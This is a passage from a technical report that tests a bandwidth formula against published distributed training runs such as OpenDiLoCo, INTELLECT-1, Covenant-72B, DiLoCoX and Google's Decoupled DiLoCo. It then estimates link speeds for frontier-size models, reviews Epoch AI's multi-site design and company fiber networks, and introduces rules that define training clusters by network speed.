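The sites paused training during each merge. The formula gives 28 seconds to send 26.4 Gbit at 935 Mbit/s and 208 seconds at 127 Mbit/s, the slowest measured speed. The reported average was 300 seconds, which works out to about 88 Mbit/s, or 70 percent of the slowest measured speed. Part of the loss probably comes from the merging software, an open-source library for poorly connected computers, and part from internet connections that vary from hour to hour.

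An error this large hardly affects utilization because the rounds were so long. The formula gives a utilization of at least 95 percent, and the actual figure was about 93 percent, since merges took 6.9 percent of the time.

Shorter rounds would have produced a better model. In the researchers' comparison, perplexity was 10.76 at H = 125 and 11.14 at H = 500. At H = 125, R would still have been only 26 Mbit/s, but with the same 300-second merges the chips would have been busy 77 percent of the time.

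### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect's next run was about nine times larger. According to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), it produced the first globally trained language model with 10 billion parameters, on computers provided by companies and individuals around the world. Up to 14 sites with eight H100s each took part, merging every 100 steps and sending 8 bits per parameter. Computing the 100 steps between merges took about 38 minutes, or 23 seconds per step.

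Epoch AI gives the waiting time as 7 minutes, while *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 8.3 minutes at the run's peak of about 14 sites. At that size the traffic factor is 1.86, so each site sends 149 Gbit per merge. This requires 0.35 Gbit/s if the transfer takes 7 minutes and 0.30 Gbit/s if it takes 8.3 minutes. Rounding the traffic factor up to 2 gives nearly 0.4 Gbit/s for the shorter time. If the sites had kept training during the transfer, 0.07 Gbit/s would have been enough.

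These speeds come from running the formula backwards, so they can't confirm it. They are plausible, though, because they fall within the 127–935 Mbit/s that the company measured in its earlier run. If the merging software again reached only 70 percent of the link speed, the slowest links carried about 0.4 to 0.5 Gbit/s.

### Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet and let anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips take part. A blockchain-based system scored the participants' updates and paid for useful ones. At least 70 participants contributed at some point. Each merge used at most 20 updates, with an average of 16.9.

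Each site trained for 30 steps in a fixed window of 20 minutes, uploaded its compressed outer gradient to cloud storage and downloaded the other sites' gradients. The sites used the sparse compression format from the previous section's example. At 0.22 bits per parameter, one update is 15.75 Gbit, about 2 gigabytes. The paper gives a compression ratio of more than 146, twice the 73 calculated in the previous section, because it compares against 32-bit numbers.

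Lidin and colleagues assume that no site downloads faster than 500 Mbit/s or uploads faster than 110 Mbit/s, and report an average of 70 seconds of communication per round, for a utilization of 94.5 percent. The formula disagrees:

1. Uploading one update at 110 Mbit/s takes 143 seconds.
2. With 20 sites, each site downloads 19 updates, or 299 Gbit. At 500 Mbit/s, this takes 600 seconds.
3. Even if uploads and downloads overlap completely, a merge takes 10 minutes, and utilization is 67 percent.

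Each site would have to download at 4.3 Gbit/s to finish in 70 seconds. The same paper cites a smaller run, with 8 billion parameters, 15 sites and the same speed limits, in which communication took 12 seconds. If that run used the same compression, each site downloaded 24.5 Gbit, which would take 49 seconds at 500 Mbit/s.

The limits are most likely really in megabytes per second. The downloads would then take 75 seconds for the large model and 6 seconds for the small one, much closer to the reported 70 and 12. The reported times also include compressing the updates and applying the merged result, which could account for the extra seconds in the smaller run. Alternatively, the participants' connections may have been much faster than the limits. Either way, the run isn't good evidence that a 72-billion-parameter model can train at 94.5 percent utilization over a 500 Mbit/s connection.

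However, such a connection would have been enough if the transfers had overlapped with computing. Spread over the 20 minutes of computing, the downloads would have needed 250 Mbit/s and the upload 13 Mbit/s.

The run also allows a check of the step time. Each site processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, which takes 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 40 seconds per step, that is 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from eight chips. This is about 21 percent of their rated maximum in 16-bit arithmetic, near the bottom of the 17–55 percent range Epoch AI has seen. The fixed window is a plausible reason. It has to be long enough for the slower participants, so a site that finishes its 30 steps early presumably waits. That wait counts as computing in the reported utilization.

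The finished model was competitive with models of similar size that companies had trained in single data centers. It scored 67.1 percent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but did worse on several other tests.

### DiLoCoX

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, on 20 servers with a total of 160 Nvidia A800 chips. Instead of using real long-distance links, they set the operating system to limit the connections that carried merge traffic to 1 Gbit/s. Rounds were initially 125 steps long, and training continued during the transfer. They compressed the outer gradients with a low-rank approximation, which replaces a large table of numbers with the product of smaller ones and here roughly halved the number of values. They then sent the result at 4 bits per value, or about 2 bits per parameter.

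The paper uses the same traffic formula. For a model with 100 billion 32-bit parameters and three sites, it gives 533 gigabytes per merge, which takes 1.18 hours at 1 Gbit/s. The 500 one-second steps of a round would take only 0.14 hours. In this report's terms, R is 8.5 Gbit/s, so the chips would be busy at most 12 percent of the time, even if communication fully overlapped with computation.

The paper doesn't state how many sites the 160 chips formed, so we can't calculate R directly for the real run. It does report how fast four versions of the training ran, and two of them can serve as a test:

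1. The full method processed 3,728 tokens per second and data-parallel training 10.4, which is 358 times slower. If the full method kept the chips busy, one 16-bit exchange takes as long as about 357 steps of computing.
2. Compression makes the message 8 times smaller, so it takes as long as 45 steps.
3. Without overlap, a round then lasts 125 + 45 = 170 steps' time instead of 125, and throughput falls to about 2,750 tokens per second.
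4. With overlap but no compression, the transfer takes longer than the computing. A round lasts 357 steps' time, and throughput falls to about 1,300.

The reported values were 2,197 and 1,168, which are 20 and 10 percent lower. Some shortfall is expected because the chips need time to compress the updates and the method changes H and the amount of compression during training.

A smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on two servers, allows a check of the timing. If each server was a site, one 16-bit exchange is 20.8 Gbit and takes 20.8 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. Data-parallel training ran 32 times slower than the full method (745 tokens per second against 23,880), which implies that the computation for each step took about 0.67 seconds and processed about 16,000 tokens. This is close to 16,384 tokens, or 1,024 for each of the 16 chips, which is the kind of batch size engineers choose.

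The 107-billion-parameter result is weaker evidence about link requirements than its headline suggests. At 3,728 tokens per second, the chips together performed 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 5 percent of their rated maximum. This made the steps long, so the run needed only about 0.36 Gbit/s. At a more typical 30 percent of the maximum, it would have needed over 2 Gbit/s, more than twice what the link could carry.

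The demonstration also lasted only 4,000 steps, or about 32 merges at the initial H. The final loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for data-parallel training. That difference is 7.7 percent, about twice the largest gap in Charles and colleagues' scaling-law study, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible.

### Google's run across four regions

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes the 12-billion-parameter run, which used eight sites in the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Each round was 24 steps, and the sites sent a twenty-fourth of the model at every step. At 16 bits per parameter and a traffic factor of 1.75, each site sends 14 Gbit per step. This takes 2.8 to 7 seconds at the link speeds of 2–5 Gbit/s that Douillard gives.

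Whether that is fast enough depends on the step time, which the paper reports only relative to a single-site run. But the paper also includes a data-parallel run over the same links, and that run's slowdown is enough to test the formula without knowing the link speed or the step time.

Data-parallel steps took more than 10 to 20 times as long as normal. If the slowdown was in that range, exchanging the whole model took as long as computing 9 to 19 steps. DiLoCo sends a twenty-fourth as much data per step, so its transfers should take 38 to 79 percent of a step and never delay the chips. This agrees with the paper, which reports that synchronization fitted within a single step and that the run across several sites was about as fast as the run at one site. Given these ratios, a step would take roughly 3.5 to 19 seconds at 2–5 Gbit/s.

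The agreement is limited because a reported slowdown of "more than" 10 to 20 times doesn't rule out one of more than 25 times, which would have meant that DiLoCo's transfers didn't fit either. The researchers also note that they reserved no extra bandwidth, so the comparison understates how well data-parallel training would perform in a planned large run, for which a company would buy the capacity in advance.

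### The simulated 5-billion-parameter model

The same paper simulates a 5-billion-parameter model at two and eight sites, with steps of 1 and 5 seconds. It defines utilization as Douillard and colleagues do.

The data-parallel results fit the formula after one adjustment. The forward pass takes about a third of a step, and no gradients exist until it ends. The transfer can then run alongside the backward pass. At utilization u the whole step lasts t/u, so the transfer has t/u − t/3 seconds:

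W = f × N × b / (t × (1/u − 1/3))

With two sites, 1-second steps and 95 percent utilization, this gives 80/0.72 = 111 Gbit/s, and the simulated value is 113. For utilizations from 50 to 95 percent, all 16 simulated values are within about 3 percent of the formula. At 99 percent, the formula gives 118 Gbit/s but the simulated value is 195, because the last layer's gradient is ready only when the computing ends, and the link must then deliver it in about a hundredth of a step.

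The DiLoCo results don't fit the calculation. As the previous section noted, the simulated speed for 95 percent utilization is below R. The same is true at 99 percent. With two sites, 1-second steps and 16 bits, the simulated speed is 2.2 Gbit/s, while R is 3.3 Gbit/s.

The simulated speed at 99 percent is 64 to 66 percent of R across both step times, both numbers of sites, and both 16-bit and 4-bit messages. This near-constant ratio rules out the step time, the number of sites and the precision as causes of the gap. The model is also unlikely to be smaller than stated, because the data-parallel results closely fit 5 billion parameters at 16 bits.

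If the simulator gave each of the two fragments in transit the full link speed, as suggested earlier, the link would need about 1.7 Gbit/s for 99 percent utilization and 0.8 Gbit/s for 50 percent. The simulated values are 2.2 and 0.58 Gbit/s, so this assumption does not account for them, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a single step time, but real sites run at different speeds. In the OpenDiLoCo run, all four sites had the same kind of GPU but different processors and amounts of memory, so they finished their 500 steps at different times and the fastest had to wait. That wait is in addition to the 6.9 percent.

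Google's researchers tested a harder case, in which half of the eight sites used one generation of its own AI chips and half used another. The slowest sites were 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers artificially added another 10 percent variation. When every merge waited for all eight sites, the chips spent 84 percent of their time on useful work. When the synchronizer merged whatever had arrived after a short grace period, that share rose to 100 percent, and the model was about as good. Without the grace period, merges often included only one site, and the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7.

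Slow sites make rounds longer, which lowers the required rate. A fast link can't remove this kind of waiting, however.

The formula also uses a single link speed. In a ring, every site passes on data at the pace of the slowest connection, and OpenDiLoCo's fastest link was seven times as fast as its slowest. With cloud storage, each site's transfer speed depends only on its own connection, but a late upload can still delay the other sites. To deal with this, Covenant-72B's operators recruited more participants than they needed. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the merge used 16.9, so others could replace a participant that dropped out.

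Software takes time as well. Covenant-72B's 70 seconds include preparing the update, compressing it and running the outer optimizer. A faster link would not shorten these steps. OpenDiLoCo's operators measured speed with a standard network-testing tool, which gave a higher figure than the merges achieved. That loss of at least 30 percent is a reason to measure W by running the actual merging software between the sites.

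Failures add traffic. A merge that restarts sends some of its data twice. A site returning after a long absence needs the current parameters and both of AdamW's running averages, which is three numbers per parameter. In Google's design, another site sends this copy in the background, taking up to one round. With eight sites, normal traffic is 1.75 copies of the model per round, so the recovery raises the load on the two sites' links to 4.75 copies, or 2.7 times R, in the direction the copy travels. For the 12-billion-parameter model, that is 38 Gbit per step, slightly more than the links could have carried even in the most favorable case above.

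In a very large run, hardware failures inside a site can matter more than bandwidth between sites. Google researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or about one failure every 26 seconds. Data-parallel training did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for eight decoupled sites, regardless of link speed.

The table compares the formula's results with the published figures. Where a run's operators didn't publish the link speed, the table gives the speed calculated from the waiting time.

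| Run | N | M | H | Bits per parameter | Link speed | Formula | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDiLoCo | 1.1 billion | 4 | 500 | 16 | 127–935 Mbit/s | 28–208 s per merge | 300 s |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | up to 14 | 100 | 8 | 0.30–0.35 Gbit/s, inferred | No independent test | 7–8.3 min per merge |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | up to 20 | 30 | 0.22 | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up | At least 600 s per merge | 70 s |
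| DiLoCoX, without overlap | 107 billion | Not stated | 125 at first | About 2 | 1 Gbit/s, imposed | 2,750 tokens/s | 2,197 tokens/s |
| DiLoCoX, without compression | 107 billion | Not stated | 125 | 16 | 1 Gbit/s, imposed | 1,300 tokens/s | 1,168 tokens/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, real run | 12 billion | 8 | 24 | 16, assumed | 2–5 Gbit/s | Transfer takes 38–79% of a step | Fits within a step |
| Simulation, data-parallel, 95% utilization | 5 billion | 2 | 1 | 16 | Result of the simulation | 111 Gbit/s | 113 Gbit/s |
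| Simulation, Decoupled DiLoCo, 99% utilization | 5 billion | 2 | 24 | 16 | Result of the simulation | 3.3 Gbit/s | 2.2 Gbit/s |

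## Link Speeds That Would Suffice for Frontier-Size Models

The largest run in the previous section had 107 billion parameters, about a tenth of the 1.05 trillion that Mistral reports for Mistral Large 4. The formula for the required rate works at any size, but the experiments on model quality cover only much smaller models.

The table applies the formula to three models: one the size of Mistral Large 4, one with 10 trillion parameters, and the 72-trillion-parameter model that Epoch AI imagined training at 23 sites. In each case, the sites merge every 100 steps, each step takes 5 seconds, and the link sends data throughout the round.

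| Parameters | Sites | Traffic factor | Required rate at 16 bits | Required rate at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion | 2 | 1 | 34 Gbit/s | 8.4 Gbit/s |
| 1.05 trillion | 8 | 1.75 | 59 Gbit/s | 15 Gbit/s |
| 10 trillion | 2 | 1 | 320 Gbit/s | 80 Gbit/s |
| 10 trillion | 8 | 1.75 | 560 Gbit/s | 140 Gbit/s |
| 72 trillion | 23 | 1.91 | 4.4 Tbit/s | 1.1 Tbit/s |

In the first row, one copy of the model is 16.8 Tbit, and a site has 500 seconds to send it. Most of these speeds are ordinary by data center standards. At Fairwater, Microsoft's newest data center design, each GPU has an 800 Gbit/s connection to the other GPUs, which is 2.5 times what an entire site would need to merge a 10-trillion-parameter model with one other site at 16 bits.

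The 4-bit column assumes that the partial sums in the ring also fit into 4 bits. If the 23 sites sent each other their original 4-bit updates instead, each would need 12.7 Tbit/s, nearly three times as much as with an uncompressed ring. If the sites stopped training for each merge, the 34 Gbit/s in the first row would become 640 Gbit/s at 95 percent utilization.

### Changing the step time and the round length

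The choice of 100 steps and 5 seconds matters a great deal. For the 1.05-trillion-parameter model at two sites and 16 bits, the required rate ranges from 1.1 to 560 Gbit/s:

| Step time | H = 30 | H = 100 | H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 560 Gbit/s | 168 Gbit/s | 34 Gbit/s |
| 5 seconds | 112 Gbit/s | 34 Gbit/s | 6.7 Gbit/s |
| 30 seconds | 19 Gbit/s | 5.6 Gbit/s | 1.1 Gbit/s |

The 10-trillion-parameter model needs 9.5 times these speeds. The 72-trillion-parameter model, at 23 sites and 4 bits, needs 33 times these speeds, or 37 Gbit/s to 18 Tbit/s.

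The developer chooses H, but the step time follows from the size of the cluster and the training schedule. Epoch AI's hypothetical run has 18 total parameters for each active one and 500 training tokens per active parameter. It lasts 100 days and uses the critical batch size from the formula of Bergsma and colleagues. If the two smaller models follow the same recipe, their steps are much longer than 5 seconds:

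| Parameters | Training tokens | Power for the whole run | Step time | Required rate at H = 100 and 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion | 29 trillion | 2 MW | 47 s | 3.5 Gbit/s (2 sites) |
| 10 trillion | 280 trillion | 190 MW | 14 s | 113 Gbit/s (2 sites) |
| 72 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 10 GW | 4.8 s | 4.6 Tbit/s (23 sites) |

On this schedule, a model the size of Mistral Large 4 could train at two sites over a link as slow as the ones Google used for its 12-billion-parameter run. The step times are rough estimates because all three runs are far larger than the experiments behind the batch-size formula.

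The power column matters as much as the link speed because it indicates which runs would need several sites. A 2-megawatt run fits in part of one building, so a developer would split it only if the chips were already in different places. The 10-trillion-parameter model needs about a quarter of the 800 megawatts of spare capacity that Epoch AI found at a single gas plant. Finishing that run in 20 days would take about 1 gigawatt, and the shorter steps would raise the required rate to about 570 Gbit/s. Only the 72-trillion-parameter run clearly needs more power than one location can easily supply.

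### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's plan for a 72-trillion-parameter run is the most detailed public plan for training at many sites, and it does not use DiLoCo. It places data centers next to 23 gas plants between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia, with about 51,000 racks and 3.7 million GPUs in total. The run would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run at the time. Epoch AI says a real developer would spend much of this computing power on other work, such as generating synthetic data, and treats the pure training run as a stress test.

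The sites average their gradients after every step over a two-way ring, so each link carries slightly less than one copy of the gradient (1.15 Pbit at 16 bits) in each direction per step. Epoch AI chose 6 Pbit/s links so that the exchange would take no more than 5 percent of a step, or 250 milliseconds, even if the chips did nothing else during it.

One pair of optical fibers carries 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s, or 51.2 Tbit/s in each direction, so each link needs about 120 pairs. The cost breaks down as follows:

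| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Burying the cable | 4,800 km at $53,000 per km | $256 million |
| The fiber itself | 4,800 km at $6,700 per km | $32 million |
| Network switches | 23 sites with 240 switches each | $120 million |
| Total | | about $410 million |

Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion, so the network adds less than half a percent to the construction cost and less than 0.2 percent to the total. Epoch AI leaves out amplifiers, which it expects to add less than $5 million.

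The table also omits optical transceivers, the devices that put each channel onto the fiber. Each link needs 7,500 of them at each end, or 345,000 for the ring. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion and raise the network's total to $2.1 billion. The network would then add 2.4 percent to the cost of construction, or 0.9 percent to the combined cost of construction and racks. Epoch AI's conclusion that the network is affordable still holds after this correction, but its figure of "under 1 percent of construction" may not.

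### From 6 Pbit/s to 0.55 Tbit/s

The first table gives a total of 1.1 Tbit/s per site for the same model at 4 bits. Each site in the ring has two links, so each link carries 0.55 Tbit/s, about 10,900 times less than 6 Pbit/s. Merging every 100 steps accounts for a factor of 100, and using 4 bits instead of 16 accounts for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 27 arises because Epoch AI's links are busy for only 0.18 seconds of each 5-second step, while the links in the first table send continuously.

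Data-parallel training can recover most of that factor of 27 without any change to the training method. In the previous section's simulation, the chips sent gradients during the backward pass, and the formula that fitted the results gives about 0.31 Pbit/s per link here:

| Design | Speed of each link | Fiber pairs per link |
|---|---|---|
| Merge every step at 16 bits, within 5 percent of the step | 6 Pbit/s | 117 |
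| Merge every step at 16 bits, overlapping the backward pass, 95% utilization | 0.31 Pbit/s | 6 |
| Merge every 100 steps at 16 bits, full overlap | 2.2 Tbit/s | 3 of the 64 channels on one pair |
| Merge every 100 steps at 4 bits, full overlap | 0.55 Tbit/s | 1 of the 64 channels on one pair |

Epoch AI acknowledges that its no-overlap assumption is pessimistic. With or without that assumption, a company that has to dig its own trench saves almost nothing by going from six pairs of fibers to a single channel, because burying the cable makes up most of the $410 million and a trench costs the same for one pair as for 117. A company can avoid the cost of the trench by renting a channel on someone else's cable.

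### Which existing links are fast enough

The formula can also show how large a model each kind of link supports. The table assumes two sites, 16 bits per parameter, 5-second steps and full overlap:

| Link | Speed | Largest model, merging every step | Largest model, merging every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 Mbit/s | 19 million parameters | 1.9 billion |
| Business internet line | 10 Gbit/s | 3.1 billion | 310 billion |
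| One network port on an Nvidia AI server | 400 Gbit/s | 125 billion | 12.5 trillion |
| One fiber pair | 51.2 Tbit/s | 16 trillion | 1,600 trillion |
| MAREA transatlantic cable | 200 Tbit/s | 63 trillion | 6,300 trillion |

Home connections are far too slow for a trillion-parameter model. At 60 Mbit/s, sending one 16-bit copy of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model takes 3.2 days, so the sites could merge only about 30 times in a 100-day run. Even with 4 bits per parameter, eight sites would need 34 hours per round.

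A 10 Gbit/s business line is borderline. For this model, two sites would need rounds of 1,680 seconds, or 336 steps of 5 seconds each. Eight sites using 4 bits would need only 147 steps. Published experiments have used rounds this long, but on models at least a hundred times smaller. With the 47-second steps of the 100-day schedule, two sites on the same line could merge every 36 steps, which the evidence supports much better.

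Epoch AI uses the same kind of line to argue that ordinary internet connections are unworkable for training at scale. It calculates that a 10 Gbit/s line with a 100-millisecond delay could exchange the gradients of at most a 560-million-parameter model in under a second. The argument holds for data-parallel training with steps of a few seconds. If the exchange can take a full 500-second round instead of one second, the limit is over 500 times higher.

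A single pair of fibers could carry merges at every training step for a 16-trillion-parameter model split between two sites, or about 11 trillion parameters if the transfer can overlap only the backward pass. A company with one spare pair between two campuses can therefore use ordinary data-parallel training for models ten times the size of Mistral Large 4.

### The networks that companies have built

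Companies started with sites that were close together. SemiAnalysis's *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) reports that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centers and was connecting a group of sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, with high-bandwidth fiber. Three of these sites are about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth is about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. Epoch AI estimates, based on the likely amount of computation, that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighboring buildings using between 20 and 200 megawatts.

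In a test over a longer distance, Nvidia first trained the 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number of GPUs split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. Speed fell from 51 to 49 percent of the chips' rated maximum, so the split run kept over 96 percent of the original speed. The software adds up the gradients inside each site before sending anything over the long link, so each site acts as a single participant in the all-reduce. It also sends the data in chunks while the chips compute.

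Nvidia doesn't give the link speed or batch size, so this run can't be used to test the formula. If the GPUs were H100s and each step used 10 million tokens, a step would have taken about 14 seconds, and 0.4 to 0.6 Tbit/s would have been enough. Nvidia has an interest in reporting a small loss because it sells the chips and the networking equipment, but a 4 percent loss is plausible at those speeds.

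In the same test, Nvidia measured a latency of 21 milliseconds for a 2,000-kilometer round trip. Light in fiber would need only 10, so the cable takes a longer route or the equipment adds delay. If Epoch AI's ring had twice its calculated delay, each exchange would take about 240 milliseconds, just under the limit of 250. Patel and colleagues are more pessimistic. They give 43 milliseconds for a round trip between the US coasts and say that standard synchronous training would struggle with it. Their concern applies mainly to traffic within a step. If the sites exchange data once per step and a step takes several seconds, a 43-millisecond delay wastes about 1 percent of the time, even if no computation happens during the exchange.

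Microsoft is building networks for this kind of traffic over both short and long distances. Scott Guthrie, who runs the company's cloud business, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the Atlanta site and another Fairwater building nearby would share a "one petabit network". A wide-area network then connects them to Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* A 1 Pbit/s link could exchange the gradients of a 15-trillion-parameter model in a quarter of a second, so the two neighbors could use data-parallel training without overlapping communication with computation. Chief executive Satya Nadella said in the same interview that the company aims to combine the sites' computing power for a large training job, but will also use the network for generating data and running finished models. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* adds that some of the fiber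 is new and some is cable the company bought years ago and repurposed.

Meta's 16–48 Pbit/s between a pair of regions is faster still. Even the low end of that range is more than twice the speed of the links in Epoch AI's plan, which suggests that petabit links are no longer hypothetical for the largest companies.

In 2026, smaller providers started to offer similar connections. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, announced in July that it had linked two clusters of the provider WhiteFiber, 52 miles apart, at 111.2 Tbit/s with a latency of 0.9 milliseconds. DriveNets calls this the industry's first commercial deployment, which is true only if links that companies like Microsoft build for themselves don't count. In October, WhiteFiber began selling the combined cluster to business customers. The two sites are connected by 12 strands, or six pairs, of dark fiber, which is cable that a telecom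 company has laid and rents out without equipment (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). If both announcements describe the same link, each pair carries 18.5 Tbit/s, about a third of what Epoch AI assumes.

That link could exchange the gradients of a 1.7-trillion-parameter model in a quarter of a second. A provider without its own long-distance cables can therefore offer data-parallel training for models the size of Mistral Large 4, at least over 83 kilometers.

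Equipment makers expect more demand. According to CRN's *Nvidia*, the cloud company CoreWeave was among the first customers for Spectrum-XGS, an Nvidia product that adapts network traffic to the distance between data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, chips and optical equipment for the same purpose. It also reports that Google introduced a network called Virgo in 2026 to connect a whole campus as one system.

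Google's run across four regions over 2–5 Gbit/s is the exception among these projects. Douillard reports that data-parallel training needed 198 Gbit/s in a simulation with eight data centers, but that too is trivial for a company with petabit links.

### Do large firms need to merge infrequently?

For a company with its own fiber, the argument against DiLoCo is mainly the price of chips. In the 10-gigawatt design, the data centers and racks cost about $240 billion, so wasting 1 percent of the computing power costs $2.4 billion, more than the whole network including transceivers. Infrequent merging usually raises the loss, and each 1 percent increase in loss takes 23 to 34 percent more compute to make up.

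Data-parallel training over long links also wastes time, up to 5 percent in Epoch AI's plan. If we add that to the cost of the network, infrequent merging could use about 6 percent more compute before it cost more than data-parallel training. That much extra compute corresponds to a loss gap of 0.2 to 0.3 percent. In the scaling-law study by Charles and colleagues, the gap was 0.29 percent for four sites at 10 billion parameters and 1.1 percent for eight sites at 2.4 billion. DiLoCo would break even at best with four sites, and would probably cost more with 23 unless the gap keeps shrinking in much larger models.

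This comparison assumes that the fiber exists when the chips arrive. Epoch AI expects permitting for a network across many states to be complicated. If the racks are useful for five years, each month they sit idle for lack of a cable costs about $2.5 billion. A developer could avoid the delay by renting one 800 Gbit/s channel between each pair of neighboring sites, which is enough to merge the 72-trillion-parameter model every 100 steps at 4 bits.

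Epoch AI's planned ring would also need about 240 strands of fiber over 3,000 miles, or roughly 700,000 fiber miles. That is six times the 120,000 fiber miles Microsoft added across the US in a year. Microsoft was probably counting each strand separately, since that many miles of cable would go around the Earth almost five times. But if transfers overlap the backward pass, 12 strands are enough, or 36,000 fiber miles. Fiber is therefore a real constraint only for a developer whose software can't overlap the transfer with the computation.

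Hardware failures are a stronger argument for DiLoCo. The failure simulation in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* covers several cluster sizes besides the 1.2 million chips mentioned earlier. The table shows the share of time spent on useful training:

| Chips | Data-parallel | 4 decoupled sites | 8 decoupled sites | 16 decoupled sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
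| 600,000 | 69% | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 82% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 73% | 80% | 86% |

The data-parallel runs in this table can continue with fewer chips after a failure, but the whole cluster has to stop and reorganize each time. The paper's rule of thumb is that a run with M decoupled sites spends the same share of its time on useful work as a single data-parallel cluster with 1/M as many chips.

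At this rate, Epoch AI's design with 3.7 million GPUs would have a failure every 8.5 seconds, which is less than two training steps. Data-parallel training would do useful work less than 40 percent of the time. Each of the 23 sites has about 160,000 GPUs, so by the rule of thumb, decoupled sites would do useful work about 88 percent of the time and get at least 2.2 times as much done. That gain is larger than the likely loss from infrequent merging. If the compute penalty grows as a power of the number of sites, Charles and colleagues' results imply that training across 23 sites would take 1.4 to 1.8 times as much compute, though the real penalty could grow faster.

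This comparison depends mainly on the failure rate, and the researchers assumed a high one. If each chip failed only once in four years, data-parallel training would do useful work roughly 63 percent of the time and decoupled sites at least 88 percent. The advantage of decoupled sites would then be a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, and the two methods would be close. Epoch AI also assumes that the chips reach only 30 percent of their rated maximum, which may already allow for some lost time. A developer could also reduce the time lost to failures, for example by speeding up the reorganization after each one.

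Slow chips cause the same kind of loss. Patel and colleagues note that in synchronous training, one chip running 10 percent slower delays the entire run by 10 percent. They cite a ByteDance run in which slowing chips gradually cut performance from 40 to 30 percent of the rated maximum before engineers removed them. With DiLoCo, a slow chip holds back only its own site, as long as the merge doesn't wait for every site.

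The last reason is spare chips, and here data-parallel training does badly even for a company that owns all the sites. In Google's experiment with four permanent sites, extra sites were available for half of the computation:

| Extra sites | Best possible training time | DiLoCo | Data-parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

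The times are relative to a run with the four sites alone. DiLoCo matched the best possible time in every case, while data-parallel training got slower with one, two or four extra sites. Newly added sites lack reserved bandwidth, and each needs a copy of the model before it can join the training. A company could fix the bandwidth problem by connecting all its sites with fast fiber, but few would do that for chips that are available only at night.

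Decoupled training also makes flexible power use easier. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they reduced their consumption for about 22 hours a year. Sites in different regions would probably cut back at different times. A data-parallel run would have to redistribute its batch each time a site cut back, while in a decoupled run the other sites would keep training.

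These arguments suggest that if large firms adopt DiLoCo, they will do so more for reliability and spare capacity than to save bandwidth. Google's paper describes low bandwidth as an inherited benefit rather than the design's main purpose. Epoch AI likewise thinks that leading companies are unlikely to train over the internet, and attributes Google DeepMind's and Meta's research partly to their interest in old hardware and fault tolerance. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all used synchronous training, and predicted a shift back to asynchronous methods as clusters grew.

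A developer could also combine the two methods, using data-parallel training among neighboring buildings with petabit links and synchronizing the groups every 30 or 100 steps over longer distances. Grouping the 23 sites into eight would keep the number of model copies within the range that researchers have tested. Each group would have about 460,000 chips, and useful work would fall from 88 to roughly 75 percent at one failure per chip per year. With H = 30 and 16 bits, each group would need 13 Tbit/s, about a quarter of the capacity of one fiber pair.

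Much of the other work Epoch AI expects a 10-gigawatt cluster to do doesn't need merges. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score best. A site that only produces answers downloads new versions of the model but never sends gradients. In INTELLECT-2, a run that Prime Intellect spread over more than 800 computers, the machines that generated answers used four times as much computing power as the ones that trained the model. A site with a 10 Gbit/s line could download a new version of a 1.05-trillion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits per parameter, every 28 minutes.

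## Rules That Identify a Training Cluster by Its Network Speed

Two sites can merge a trillion-parameter model over a link of a few dozen Gbit/s. Since 2023, lawmakers and researchers have written several rules for deciding which chips count as one cluster based on network speed, with thresholds between 25 and 300 Gbit/s. None is in force today, but they are the main attempts so far to define a training cluster in legal language.

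### Four definitions

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to machines in a single data center that were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second (Code of Federal Regulations, *EO 14110*, 2024). "Transitively" means that machines A and C count as connected if both connect to B. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

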